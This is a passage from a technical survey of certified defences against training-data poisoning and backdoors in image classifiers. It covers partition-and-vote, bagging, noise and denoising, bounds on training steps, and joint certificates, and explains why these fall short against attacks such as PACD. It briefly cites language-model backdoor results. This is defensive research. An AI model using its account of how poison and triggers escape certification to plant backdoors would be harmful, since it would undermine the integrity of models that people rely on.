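To find the source of a problem, the developer can retrain the model without each data source in turn and certify every version on the trusted images. If certified accuracy on ships rises without one archive, that archive is suspect. The developer should also compare how much each archive helps different classes. Suppose an archive raises certified accuracy by 9 points in most classes, but poison reduces the gain for ships to 4. The archive still looks helpful for ships unless the developer compares them with other classes. Chance differences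 between training runs could also produce a gap of this size, so the developer would need to repeat the comparison.

With ten sources, this takes at least eleven training runs. Using smaller networks would reduce the computation. PACD's poison transferred from a 20-layer network to deeper ones, so a small network may well reveal poison meant for a large one. The check could fail if the attacker spread the poison over several sources, because removing any one of them would leave the rest. It would also miss a backdoor if the developer tested only ordinary images. Running two versions side by side after release could help, because a version trained without the poisoned source should still certify triggered inputs.

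A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. If a curator publishes a hash for each picture, a developer can block split-view poisoning by rejecting any download that does not match its hash. A team that reuses an archive of generated images can check it the same way, as long as the attacker could not also have changed the hash.

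A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash. It cannot reveal poison that was already there, such as a malicious edit captured in a Wikipedia snapshot or a pattern a diffusion model learned from poisoned images. Hash checks also reject harmless changes. If a website recompresses its images, they will all fail the check, and the developer will lose clean data along with any poison. For frontrunning, the web-scale study proposes changing the timing instead, for example by taking snapshots in random order or giving moderators time to undo bad edits before a snapshot includes them.

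## Guarantees against poisoned training data

A poisoning certificate guarantees that training on any data set within a stated poisoning budget would give the same prediction at a particular input. Trusted test images and file hashes can expose some kinds of poison, but they cannot prove that poison had no effect on a prediction.

The developer must compute the certificate from the collected data, which may already contain poison. The guarantee is still useful because it covers every data set that differs from the collected one by no more than the budget. If the clean data set is among them, a model trained on it would have given the same answer.

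### Partition and vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into k parts that do not overlap, trains one model on each part, and returns the class with the most votes. A hash function assigns each example to a part using only that example's contents. For images, the hash is the sum of the pixel values modulo k. Inserting or deleting an example therefore changes only one part and at most one vote.

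Suppose 250 models classify a picture, with 140 votes for "ship", 60 for "truck" and the other 50 spread over other classes. At worst, each inserted or deleted example turns one "ship" vote into a "truck" vote, which narrows the lead by two. After 39 changes the count is 101 to 99, and "ship" still wins. After 40 it is 100 to 100. The method breaks ties in favour of the class with the lower number in the class list, so the certificate covers 40 changes if "ship" comes before "truck" in the list and 39 if it comes after. As a formula, the certificate covers

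⌊(n_A − n_B − t)/2⌋ changes,

where n_A and n_B are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Modifying an image counts as two changes because it amounts to deleting the original and inserting the altered version, which may be assigned to a different part. The same vote therefore tolerates only 20 modified examples, or 19 if "truck" wins ties.

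The proof requires that each example affect only the model trained on its part, and that training on the same part always produce the same model. Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part before training and fix the random seed. They also had to correct existing code that normalized pixel values using constants computed from the whole training set, because one poisoned image could have slightly affected every model.

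The experiments used a small convolutional network. The median certificate in the table is the number of insertions or deletions at which half the test images are still certified with the correct class. The training times are totals for all the models on one graphics card.

| Data set | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
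| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | 5.0 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 |

No certificate can exceed k/2, half the number of models, so a larger guarantee needs more models, each trained on fewer examples. This works well on MNIST, where the vote was still accurate with 3,000 models trained on about 20 digits each. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 lowered the median certificate because the individual models became much weaker. The correct class got about 88 of the 250 votes on average, so a 140-to-60 vote would be unusually decisive. With 1,000 models, the vote was wrong on more than half the test images, so there is no median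 certificate.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also extends to backdoors, as long as the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data. On MNIST, the median certificates cover more than the 300 triggered images that Lorenz and colleagues added in their smallest test. However, their backdoor targeted a test-time certifier, and a vote of this kind protects only the prediction. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refines the method and gets larger certificates by using each example in several of the models.

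### Random label flips

Developers can also apply randomized smoothing to the training set, rather than adding noise to a test image. They train a separate model on each of many randomly altered copies of the training data, then take a majority vote of the models' predictions. If the vote is decisive despite large random changes to the data, a small deliberate change cannot overturn it.

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld et al., 2020) provides a guarantee against an attacker who changes only training labels. In principle, the method requires the developer to train many classifiers, each on labels flipped at random with a fixed probability. The paper restricts the method to linear classifiers, for which the developer can calculate a bound on the result without this repeated training. This makes the guarantee deterministic and adds very little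 computation. The linear classifier can still use features from a neural network, provided that the network learned them without labels.

According to Levine and Feizi, this method certified half the CIFAR-10 test images against 175 flipped labels. On MNIST, it certified half against fewer than 200, with an ordinary accuracy below 60%. Their own version of partition and vote for label flips did better. Each model can train on all the images, but only on the labels in its own part. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the median certificate was 392 flipped labels and the vote was 89% accurate, twice the accuracy of the general method with the same number of models.

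That improvement depends on trusting the images, and none of these label-flip guarantees covers clean-label poison.

### Random subsets

Another option is to train each model on a random subset of the data, a technique known as bagging. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, derive how large a lead the winning class needs. Suppose the developer draws n_s examples from n, allowing repeats, and the attacker modifies ρ of the n. A subset avoids all the modified examples with probability

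q = (1 − ρ/n)^n_s.

In the worst case, poison switches the vote of every subset that contains it from the winner to the runner-up. The winner loses a share 1 − q of the votes and the runner-up gains the same share, so the certificate requires a lead of at least 2(1 − q).

With 50,000 training images, 10 of them modified, the probability q that a random subset of 1,000 contains no modified images is about 0.82, so the winning class must lead by 36 percentage points. Subsets of 100 would reduce the required lead to 4 points, but models trained on 100 images are much less accurate. With subsets of 1,000, even a unanimous vote can tolerate at most 34 modified images. If the data were instead split into fifty separate parts of 1,000, a unanimous vote could tolerate at most 12, because each modified image can affect two parts.

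The developer has to estimate the vote shares from a limited number of trained models, so the guarantee is probabilistic. Levine and Feizi report larger median certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than the first bagging method, which another team published. Chen and colleagues prove a tighter bound for bagging than that team did and report better certified accuracy on the same two data sets.

Their framework also covers partly trusted data, which matters for scraped datasets. A developer who trusts part of the collection, such as the original CIFAR-10 images, can include that part in every subset and draw at random only from the rest. The models then remain reasonably accurate even when few examples are drawn at random.

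### Noise on the training images

The guarantees from partitioning and bagging hold even if the attacker replaces an example with anything. A clean-label attacker makes only small changes to each example, so a guarantee that assumes a limit on the size of the changes could in principle cover many more poisoned examples.

In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) add Gaussian noise to every training image, remove it with a downloaded diffusion model, and train a classifier on the result. They repeat this with fresh noise and let the classifiers vote. If the top class gets a share p_A of the votes, the prediction is certified against changes to the training set up to a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the same formula as for test images.

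Hong and colleagues define the distance between two training sets as the sum of the changes to all the images. The smoothing proof also holds for the straight-line distance between the two sets, with each set treated as one long list of pixel values. The straight-line distance is never larger than the sum. On either measure, small changes to thousands of images add up.

They trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models at 15 seconds each, which took 1.7 days on one high-end graphics card. The models' ordinary accuracy ranged from 92% to 58%, depending on σ, which roughly limits the possible certified accuracy. Even if all 10,000 models agreed, a failure rate of one in a thousand would cap the certified distance at about 3.2σ. Certified distances were also small for an earlier defence that added noise to whole training sets. Levine and Feizi note that its largest certificate for 13,007 MNIST images was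 a distance of 2 pixels.

Measured protection was much stronger than certified protection. In one test, the attacker altered 500 images by up to 16 brightness levels per pixel value to make a model misclassify a chosen image. The attack succeeded 65% of the time against ordinary training. Training a single model on images denoised at σ = 0.1 cut this to 9% but also lowered accuracy from 92.3% to 86.5%. The attacker's total change could be as large as 78 in straight-line distance, over 200 times the largest change that could be certified with 10,000 models at that noise level.

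Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap. The certificates may understate robustness, or current attacks may make poor use of the changes they are allowed. If the second is right, a better attack could succeed where these failed, and a developer who trains only one denoised model has no proof that the model would resist it.

### Bounds on every training step

Certification can also track an ordinary training run directly, without an ensemble. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) presents a general form of this approach, developed from preliminary versions published in 2024. Lorenz and colleagues also published related methods in 2024.

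The certifier starts from the model's known initial weights. At each training step, it computes the lowest and highest gradients that any permitted poison could produce, and uses them to update a range for every weight. After training, these ranges contain every model that the attacker could have caused. If all models within the ranges give the same prediction at a test input, the certifier certifies that prediction. It can check this with bounds like those used in interval bound propagation, with intervals for the weights instead of the pixels.

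The poisoning budget can take several forms. The attacker might replace up to n examples with arbitrary ones, or change up to n examples by at most ε per feature. The guarantee assumes that the initial weights, the order of the examples and settings such as the learning rate stay fixed, so it applies to one particular training run.

The ranges can grow much faster than the attacker's real influence. For example, a model with a single weight v learns the average of its training values, which is 0.2, and the attacker can shift every value by up to 0.03. Training starts at v = 0, and each step moves v halfway to the average. After one step, v lies between 0.085 and 0.115. After two steps, the true range is 0.1275 to 0.1725.

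Interval arithmetic gives 0.1125 to 0.1875 for the second step because it treats v and its gradient as independent. It combines the highest v with the gradient that belongs to the lowest v, which can't happen in a real training run. After ten steps, the true range is 0.06 wide and the computed one is 3.4 wide. A lower learning rate only delays this widening. If each step moved v by 1% of the distance to the average, the computed range would be 0.5 wide after 225 steps and 5.2 wide after 450.

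Simplifying the formula first would remove this error, but the formulas for a neural network do not simplify so neatly. Sosnin and colleagues also describe tighter alternatives, which track relations between weights but require solving optimization problems at each step.

### Exact certification on small problems

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids the loose bounds by writing the entire process as one optimization problem. Its variables include a yes-or-no choice for whether the attacker modifies each example, the modified values, and the weights after every training step. The objective is whatever the attacker wants to optimize, such as the number of misclassified test points.

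The solver searches for attacks and also computes an upper limit on the damage any attack could do. Any solution it finds is a real attack, so the worst possible damage is at least that bad. Suppose it has found an attack that causes 6 errors on 40 test points and has proved that no attack can cause more than 9. The certified accuracy is then 31 out of 40, or 77.5%. When the damage from the worst attack found equals the upper limit, that attack is the most damaging one possible and the guarantee is exact.

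The experiments used single-layer linear models and at most 320 training examples, with a limit of one hour on eight processor threads. On a two-class problem with 100 training points, the solver could prove the exact answer only for budgets of up to five flipped labels. Even five labels can be chosen from 100 in about 75 million ways. For larger budgets, it still produced a valid certificate, though perhaps not the best one.

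In the same experiments, the earlier methods that bound each step certified 0% of the test points. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to using smaller data sets than in earlier work. That is plausible, since each example has more influence on the average gradient in a smaller data set. The result still shows that these bounds can be useless even for a linear model.

### Comparing the budgets with PACD's

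In its main CIFAR-10 experiment, PACD changed about 4,500 images by up to 0.03 per pixel value. The table compares this with the maximum some of these methods could certify on CIFAR-10 if the vote were unanimous.

| Method | What the budget limits | Largest possible certificate | PACD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition and vote, 50 models | Inserted or deleted images | 25 | About 9,000 |
| Random subsets of 1,000 images | Modified images | 34 | About 4,500 |
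| Noise and denoising, σ = 1, 10,000 models | Straight-line distance over all images | About 3.2 | Up to about 110 |

Partition and vote would need at least 18,000 models in complete agreement to certify 9,000 changes, with each model trained on two or three images. With 50 models, each part would contain about 90 poisoned ships, so every model would train on poisoned data. Even PACD's smaller attack, which altered 500 bird pictures to weaken certified robustness on one image, counts as 1,000 changes. Certifying against it would take 2,000 models trained on 25 images each, and the vote was already wrong on most test images with 1,000 models.

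The noise-based guarantee suits a clean-label attack better because it limits the size of the changes, but the limit is still far too low. A distance of 3.2 covers three images altered by PACD's full amount. It allows a change of about a fifth of a brightness level per pixel value if spread over all 4,500 images.

Denoising might weaken PACD in practice, as it weakened the attacks that Hong and colleagues tried. They did not test PACD, which, unlike those attacks, alters a whole class and is designed to work on models trained with noise. A first test would need only one denoised training run.

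Of these methods, bounding each training step has the most suitable budget. A developer can specify exactly the changes PACD makes, which alter up to 4,500 images by at most 0.03 per pixel value and leave every label alone. But the bounds may be too loose to prove anything. Mehra and colleagues attacked a 20-layer network, and one pass through 45,000 images in batches of 200 takes 225 steps. If the ranges grow anything like those in the one-weight example, they will be far too wide by the end of training. Exact certification has the same flexible budget but is far from working at this scale, since it would have to handle about 14 million pixel values.

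### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Better engineering might increase the number of poisoned examples that a certificate can cover, but there may be a limit that no method can pass. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjecture that with N training examples, no learner can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned ones, where n is the smallest number of clean examples from which any learner can reliably classify a given input. The conjecture assumes that the attacker can insert and delete examples and knows the distribution of the clean data.

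Intuitively, if N/n of the N training examples are poisoned, a random sample of n will contain one poisoned example on average. A learner that needs n examples to learn the task therefore can't rely on getting a clean sample.

Wang and colleagues support this with an argument about telling two possible worlds apart. Suppose the correct answer at an input is "ship" in one world and "truck" in the other, and the distributions of training data in the two worlds differ by a total variation distance of δ, the largest difference in the probability of any event. A learner needs on the order of 1/δ clean examples to tell which world it is in. An attacker can make N examples from the first world look exactly like examples from the second by altering about δN of them. With δ = 0.01 and N = 50,000, the learner needs on the order of 100 examples and the attacker must alter about 500.

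This does not prove the conjecture in general. A task might require many more than 1/δ examples even for the closest pair of worlds, and the attacker would then need more than N/n changes to confuse that pair. Wang and colleagues proved that the two quantities match in three cases:

- In the easiest case, the learner can already sort inputs perfectly into k groups and only has to find out which label belongs to which group. It needs about k examples, and poisoning about 1/k of the data defeats it.
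- In the hardest, m inputs have nothing to do with each other, so the learner has to memorize each one. It needs about m examples, and the attacker needs about 1/m of the data.
- When each class is a round Gaussian cloud, the required number of examples grows as the input gets closer to being equally far from the two nearest centres. The share of poison that defeats the learner shrinks at the same rate.

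Label flips are much easier to certify against than changes to images, and the easiest case helps explain why. On a version of MNIST with only ones and sevens, Levine and Feizi certified 95.5% of the test images against 5,952 flipped labels out of 13,007 (46%). If the images alone are enough to separate the two digits, the labels are needed only to identify which group is which, so nearly half of them can be wrong.

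If the conjecture is true, partition and vote is already close to the best possible method. Splitting N training examples into parts of n gives N/n parts, and the vote tolerates a number of changes proportional to N/n. The remaining way to improve it is to find models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues used stronger automatic image alterations during training, which let the CIFAR-10 models reach the same accuracy with half as many images. They could then use about twice as many parts, which roughly doubled the certified number of changes, and on traffic signs that number more than tripled.

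Wang and colleagues also examined an apparent counterexample, a defence based on nearest neighbours that had tolerated much more poison than partition and vote where low accuracy was acceptable. That defence compared images using hand-designed features, which need little data. When they trained the voting models on the same features, partition and vote became about equally robust, as the conjecture predicts.

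The conjecture also predicts that a larger data set can withstand proportionally more poison, since n stays the same while N grows. In language-model experiments, about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every scale. This does not contradict the conjecture, because the experiments used ordinary training and the conjecture concerns the best defence available.

*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates the strength of attacks on many inputs at once. The conjecture lets the attacker choose different poison for each test input, but a real attacker has to use one poisoned data set for all of them, and poison that works on one input may do nothing to another. Certified accuracy under partition and vote is pessimistic for the same reason. This matters for PACD because it has to weaken a whole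 class with one set of images.

Even allowing for the objection, counting examples is unlikely to yield a certificate against PACD. Ignoring the constant factor, tolerating 9,000 arbitrary changes among 45,000 images would require a learner that can recognise ships from about five examples in total, which is fewer than one per class. The conjecture does not rule out a guarantee against 4,500 small changes, however, because it assumes an attacker who can replace an example with anything. Any useful guarantee against PACD will probably have to rely on each change being small.

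### The prediction and its certified radius

A poisoning certificate proves that the prediction for one fixed input x stays the same, g_D(x) = g_D′(x), for every permitted data set D′. PACD reduces the distance that x can move before the prediction changes, and a poisoning certificate would not protect that distance even if its budget were large enough.

In the linear example from the analysis of PACD, the attacker can move the boundary from 0.50 to anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55. An input at 0.2 stays on the same side of every boundary in that range, so its prediction qualifies for a poisoning certificate, even though its certified radius can shrink. If someone then moves the input to 0.47, the clean model still classifies it correctly, but a model with its boundary poisoned to 0.45 does not.

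A developer could instead compute a poisoning certificate for the perturbed input, since the methods work on any input. In this example the certificate would fail at 0.47, which would at least be a warning. But if the perturbation is large enough to fool the clean model too, the wrong answer may get a certificate. Suppose someone perturbs a picture of a ship, and 140 of 250 models vote "truck" while 60 vote "ship". The certificate proves that the models would still have chosen "truck" if about 40 training examples had been inserted or deleted, or about 20 had been modified.

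## Guarantees that cover training data and test inputs together

A joint certificate guarantees that a prediction stays the same under any poisoning within one budget combined with any test-time perturbation within another. In symbols, it states that

g_D′(x′) = g_D(x)

for every data set D′ within the poisoning budget of D and every input x′ within a distance r of x. As with a poisoning certificate, the developer can compute it from data and an input that an attacker has already altered, as long as the originals lie within the budgets.

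To defend against PACD, a developer would need a guarantee that no permitted poison could produce a model whose prediction at x changes under a perturbation smaller than r.

### Why two separate certificates are not enough

A robustness certificate holds for one training set, and a poisoning certificate holds for one test input. Neither covers an attacker who both poisons the training data and perturbs the test input.

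In the linear example from the analysis of PACD, poison can move the boundary from 0.50 to anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55. An input at 0.42 has a certified radius of 0.08 and also qualifies for a poisoning certificate, because it lies to the left of every possible boundary. But if the attacker moves the boundary to 0.45 and the input to 0.46, the prediction changes, although each move is within the limit of its own certificate. Both moves reduce the same 0.08 distance between the input and the boundary. Poisoning can remove up to 0.05 of that distance, so a joint certificate can cover only test-time perturbations smaller than 0.03.

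Backdoors are the extreme case because neither the poison nor the trigger changes the prediction on its own. An input could therefore have one certificate against poisoned training data and another against changes to the test input, and still be vulnerable to the two combined.

Computing a poisoning certificate for each perturbed input would solve the problem in principle, but there are far too many perturbed inputs to check one by one.

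### Noise on the whole training set

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, applied randomized smoothing to backdoors. Their method adds Gaussian noise to every training image, trains a model on the result, repeats this 1,000 times with fresh noise and lets the models vote. If the attacker has added a pattern δᵢ to training image i, the vote is guaranteed to stay the same as long as

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

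The right-hand side is the usual smoothing formula, with vote shares computed over trained models instead of noisy copies of one image. If the attacker adds the same trigger to m images, the left-hand side is √m times the trigger's size. So the method can cover four times as many poisoned images only if the trigger is half as large.

This guarantee applies only to triggers. It proves that a model trained with the trigger patterns in its data and a model trained without them give the same answer on the same triggered input. It does not prove that either model would give that answer if the trigger were removed from the input. If the trigger also fools models trained on clean data, the guarantee can certify a wrong answer.

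The comparison also leaves any false labels in place, because removing the patterns from the data restores only the images. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who flips labels could still succeed.

Their general theorem also allows noise on the test input. With the same Gaussian noise on everything, the squared size of the test-time perturbation would be added to the sum under the square root, giving a true joint certificate. They did not use this version because fresh noise on the test input weakens the bound. Instead, each model adds one fixed noise pattern, generated from a hash of the model's file, to every test image. The test images are then noisy, as the training images were, and the guarantee for the training data is unaffected.

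The experiments used triggers with an ℓ2 size of 0.1, equivalent to changing one pixel value by about 25 brightness levels. The table gives results for a one-pixel trigger. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The last two columns include only triggered images that fooled an ordinarily trained model.

| Data set | Ordinary accuracy, normal training | Ordinary accuracy, RAB | Triggered images classified correctly | Triggered images certified correctly |
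|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.7% | 92.6% | 41.2% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.9% | 56.7% | 42.9% | 24.5% |
| ImageNette | 93.0% | 91.6% | 38.6% | 15.9% |

The method reduces ordinary accuracy only slightly, but the setting was easy. Weber and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained networks on 60 MNIST images and 50 CIFAR-10 images, 0.1% of each training set. The guarantee covers those images but not the pre-training data. On CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.2, even complete agreement among 1,000 models would certify a total distance of only about 0.49, enough for 24 copies of the trigger.

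A filter that looks for unusual clusters in the network's internal activations offers no guarantee, but it sometimes did better. It raised accuracy on triggered MNIST images to 64.3%, although it reached only 31.4% on CIFAR-10.

### Random subsets with random flips

RAB trains every model on all the poisoned images. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) combines noise with bagging, so each model trains on only a small random subset of the data. In each subset, every pixel keeps its value with a probability such as 0.8 and otherwise switches to a different value. The method can flip labels in the same way, and it also flips pixels in the test image.

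The resulting guarantee is a joint certificate. It covers any change to a stated number of pixels in the test image, whether or not the change matches the poison. The budget counts only the number of pixels changed, so turning a black pixel white counts the same as lightening it slightly.

To find the worst case, the certifier compares how likely each outcome of the random draw is with and without the attack. Zhang and colleagues give an example with four outcomes, whose probabilities are 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 without the attack and 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 with it. Suppose the correct class gets 95% of the votes without the attack. In the worst case, all the errors fall in the fourth outcome, which the attack makes four times as likely. The share of wrong votes then grows from 5% to 20%, and the correct class still wins with 80%.

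Real data has an extremely large number of outcomes, so Zhang and colleagues group all outcomes with the same ratio between the two probabilities. Computing the exact table of certificates for MNIST took 85 hours. Using an approximation that can only make the certificates smaller reduced this to 2 hours. Training the 1,000 models took about 16 hours on one graphics card.

The next table gives results for three two-class problems. The attacker may change one pixel in the test image and one pixel in each poisoned training image. In the first row, the attacker may flip a training image's label instead of changing a pixel.

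| Problem | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy, no poison | Certified accuracy, poisoned | Share of training images poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ones and sevens | 97% | 81% | 60% | 0.5% |
| MNIST, zeros and ones | 99.5% | 98.0% | 91.9% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, airplanes and birds | 71.7% | 41.0% | 29.2% | 0.2% |

The result for zeros and ones is impressive because it covers about 380 poisoned images, whereas RAB's published certified accuracy on the same problem was already zero at 1.5%. The airplane and bird result is much weaker than it looks, because a classifier that always predicted "airplane" would have a certified accuracy of 50% at any budget.

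BagFlip could certify almost nothing against backdoors on CIFAR-10 with all ten classes. It did produce certificates on MNIST with all ten digits, but with some loss of ordinary accuracy. Bagging alone, with subsets of 100 images, was 94.5% accurate, and adding flips with a probability of 0.2 lowered this to 90.7%. An ordinary network trained on all of MNIST is more than 99% accurate, so the small subsets reduced accuracy more than the flips did.

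### Intervals from the training data to the prediction

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) provides a deterministic guarantee. It bounds every training step, as described in the previous section, to get a range for each weight. It then puts an interval around each pixel of the test image and passes both sets of intervals through the network. If the correct class has the highest score across all values in these intervals, no permitted combination of poison and perturbation can change the prediction.

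Test-time certifiers normally multiply an interval by a fixed weight, but here the weight is an interval too. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5 and its weight is 1.0. If the attacker can change the pixel by up to 0.1, the product lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If poisoned training data can instead change the weight by up to 0.1, the product lies between 0.45 and 0.55. When both can change, the product lies between 0.36 and 0.66, a range as wide as the other two added together. The two sources of uncertainty combine in this way at every connection in the network.

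FullCert covers any test-time perturbation up to an ℓ∞ limit, not just a trigger. Its poisoning budget allows the attacker to change every pixel of every training image, so it models clean-label attacks well. It also needs only one model, and in principle it doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy, because the developer trains that model normally.

The method can handle only small changes. Lorenz and colleagues tested it on Two-Moons, a toy problem with two interlocking half-circles of points, and on MNIST ones and sevens. After training from scratch, certified accuracy was 75% on Two-Moons with changes to both training data and test inputs limited to 0.001, and 60% on MNIST with both limited to 0.0001. Always giving the same answer would score about 50% on either problem.

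A change of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one brightness level, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record. An attacker who has to save the poisoned images as ordinary files therefore could not make any of the changes this certificate covers.

The paper's convergence analysis helps explain why the limits are so low. Each training step widens the ranges, and once a weight's range includes its best value, the certifier can no longer determine whether the next step should raise or lower that weight. The ranges then start to diverge. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that short training runs with small steps give the tightest bounds, but short runs also limit how much a network can learn.

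Starting from a model trained on 100 trusted examples raised certified accuracy, but certified training added less the closer that model already was to the best achievable accuracy. When it was close, most of the certified accuracy came from the trusted examples, which the attacker cannot tamper with.

### Separate limits for each kind of change

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) sets separate limits on how many training examples the attacker may alter, how far they may change each image, whether they may change its label, and how far they may change the test input. The framework covers any test-time perturbation within the test-input limit, but it does not cover inserted or deleted examples.

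The defence draws random subsets, adds noise to the images, labels and test input, and takes a vote. BagFlip does much the same, but its certificates work only for random flips, and every new kind of noise would need a new derivation. Rose and Oprea avoid this by using f-divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ. They bound the difference an attacker can cause in each part of the process and combine the bounds using general rules. For the settings BagFlip can handle, their framework gives exactly the same certificates.

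The simplest member of the family is the total variation distance, which also appeared in the argument for the Lethal Dose Conjecture. Suppose a subset contains s poisoned images, each changed by at most ε, and the test image has also changed by at most ε. With Gaussian noise on all of them, the total variation distance is at most

2Φ(ε√(s + 1) / 2σ) − 1.

The certifier averages this over the possible values of s to get the largest share of votes that the winning class can lose or any other class can gain.

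With 50,000 training images, 50 of them poisoned, a subset of 1,000 contains one poisoned image on average, and 63% of subsets contain at least one. Without noise, the certifier has to treat the votes from all of those subsets as lost, so it cannot certify anything. With ε = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the formula gives 0.20 for a subset with no poisoned images, 0.28 for one and 0.34 for two. The average over all subsets is about 0.27. If the winning class leads by about 54 percentage points, the certificate covers both the 50 poisoned images and any test-time perturbation of size 0.25. Rose and Oprea use other divergences from the same family that give tighter results.

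The advantage over RAB comes from the subsets. Suppose an attacker has changed 2% of the MNIST ones and sevens, about 260 images, by an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 each. If noise is added to the whole training set, all 260 changes count, for a total distance of about 16. At σ = 0.5, the certified distance would be only about 1.6, even if 10,000 models all agreed. A subset of 100 images would contain about two poisoned images.

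In the experiments, with a limit of 1.0 for both the poisoned images and the test image, the framework kept more than 45% certified accuracy when 2% of the training images were poisoned, while RAB's certificates became trivial beyond 0.5%. This is a clear improvement, but telling ones from sevens is another two-class problem, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would do slightly better.

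On full MNIST without a test-time perturbation, the method could certify predictions against substantially more poisoned images than bagging when each poisoned image could change by at most 1.0. At a limit of 2.0, most of that advantage was gone. Covering larger changes requires more noise, which makes the individual models less accurate, so beyond some point subsets alone work better. Plain bagging was always the most accurate when there was no poison. Adding noise to the labels helped only in two-class problems, where it extended some certificates to 3.5% of the training data.

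### A vote among models that each have a certificate

A simpler construction, which none of these four papers uses, combines partition-and-vote with ordinary robustness certificates. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

A developer splits the training data into 250 separate parts, trains a model on each part and runs a deterministic certifier on every model. For a picture of a ship, 170 models answer "ship" with a certified radius of at least 0.25. The developer counts the other 80 as votes against "ship", even though some of them probably answer "ship" too.

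Suppose an attacker inserts or deletes k training examples and also perturbs the picture by less than 0.25. The k examples affect at most k models. At least 170 − k of the certified models are exactly as they were, and each still answers "ship" for the perturbed picture. At most 80 + k models can vote for something else. "Ship" is certain to win as long as

170 − k > 80 + k,

which holds for k up to 44. With 45 changes, the vote could be tied at 125 each. For modified images, which count twice, the limit is 22.

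The same 250 models provide a range of certificates. If only 140 of them have a certified radius of 0.5, the vote tolerates 14 insertions or deletions at that radius. If 126 or fewer do, it tolerates none.

The construction can also limit an attacker's ability to force abstentions. Suppose the members are Lipschitz-bounded networks, whose computed radius falls by at most the size of the perturbation. If an attacker inserts 22 training examples and adds a trigger of size 0.125 to the test input, at least 148 models still have a radius of 0.125 or more. The system could still issue a certificate for 22 changes at that radius, so it would not have to abstain unless it required a stronger certificate.

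Randomized smoothing would fit less well, because each of its certificates has a small chance of being wrong. If that chance is the usual one in a thousand, the probability that at least one of 170 certificates is wrong could be as high as 17%. The developer would need certificates with a much lower error rate, and each would require many noisy copies for every model.

The main obstacle is how little data each model gets. With 250 parts, each CIFAR-10 model would train on only 200 images. The construction needs at least 127 certified votes to tolerate a single change, but in Levine and Feizi's experiment with 250 ordinary networks, the correct class averaged about 88 votes, even without requiring certificates. With 50 models, the correct class got about 28 votes. If all 28 were certified, the vote would tolerate two changes.

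Robust training makes this worse because it generally needs more data than ordinary training. The developer could strengthen the models by adding trusted images to every part, but the guarantee would then depend on those images being clean. The approach is most promising for easy problems, such as telling ones from sevens, where a model can learn from very few examples.

### The earlier attacks at their real budgets

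None of these methods would have covered the attacks in the earlier sections. The table compares each attack with the published joint certificate closest to it in form.

| Attack | Change to the training data | Change to the test input | Closest certificate | What that certificate covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACD, MNIST digit 8 | 0.1 per pixel, every image of the class | Any small perturbation | FullCert | 0.0001 per pixel, two digits |
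| Hypocritical poison, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 per pixel, every image | 0.03 per pixel | FullCert | 0.0001 per pixel, MNIST only |
| Random-label backdoor, MNIST | 300 to 600 added images | 16 pixels from black to white | BagFlip | One pixel |
| DIFF2, smallest poisoning test | About 150 fine-tuning images | ℓ2 size of about 1.4 | Rose and Oprea | ℓ2 size of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, classifiers only |

FullCert covers the kind of change that PACD and the hypocritical poison make to training data, but its limit on MNIST is a thousand times too small for these attacks. Rose and Oprea's framework does not solve this problem. PACD altered about a tenth of the MNIST training images, each by an ℓ2 distance of up to 2.8, and at that distance, limiting the size of each change gives a guarantee hardly better than bagging's. PACD's smaller attack, which targeted single bird pictures, altered only 1% of CIFAR-10, but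 by a distance of up to 3.3 per image.

For the random-label backdoor, the trigger is a bigger problem than the number of poisoned images. Lorenz and colleagues used a white square with an ℓ2 size of 4. A joint certificate for that size would have to cover every other change of the same size. But 16 white pixels in the right place could turn a one into something like a seven, and no useful classifier should give both the same label.

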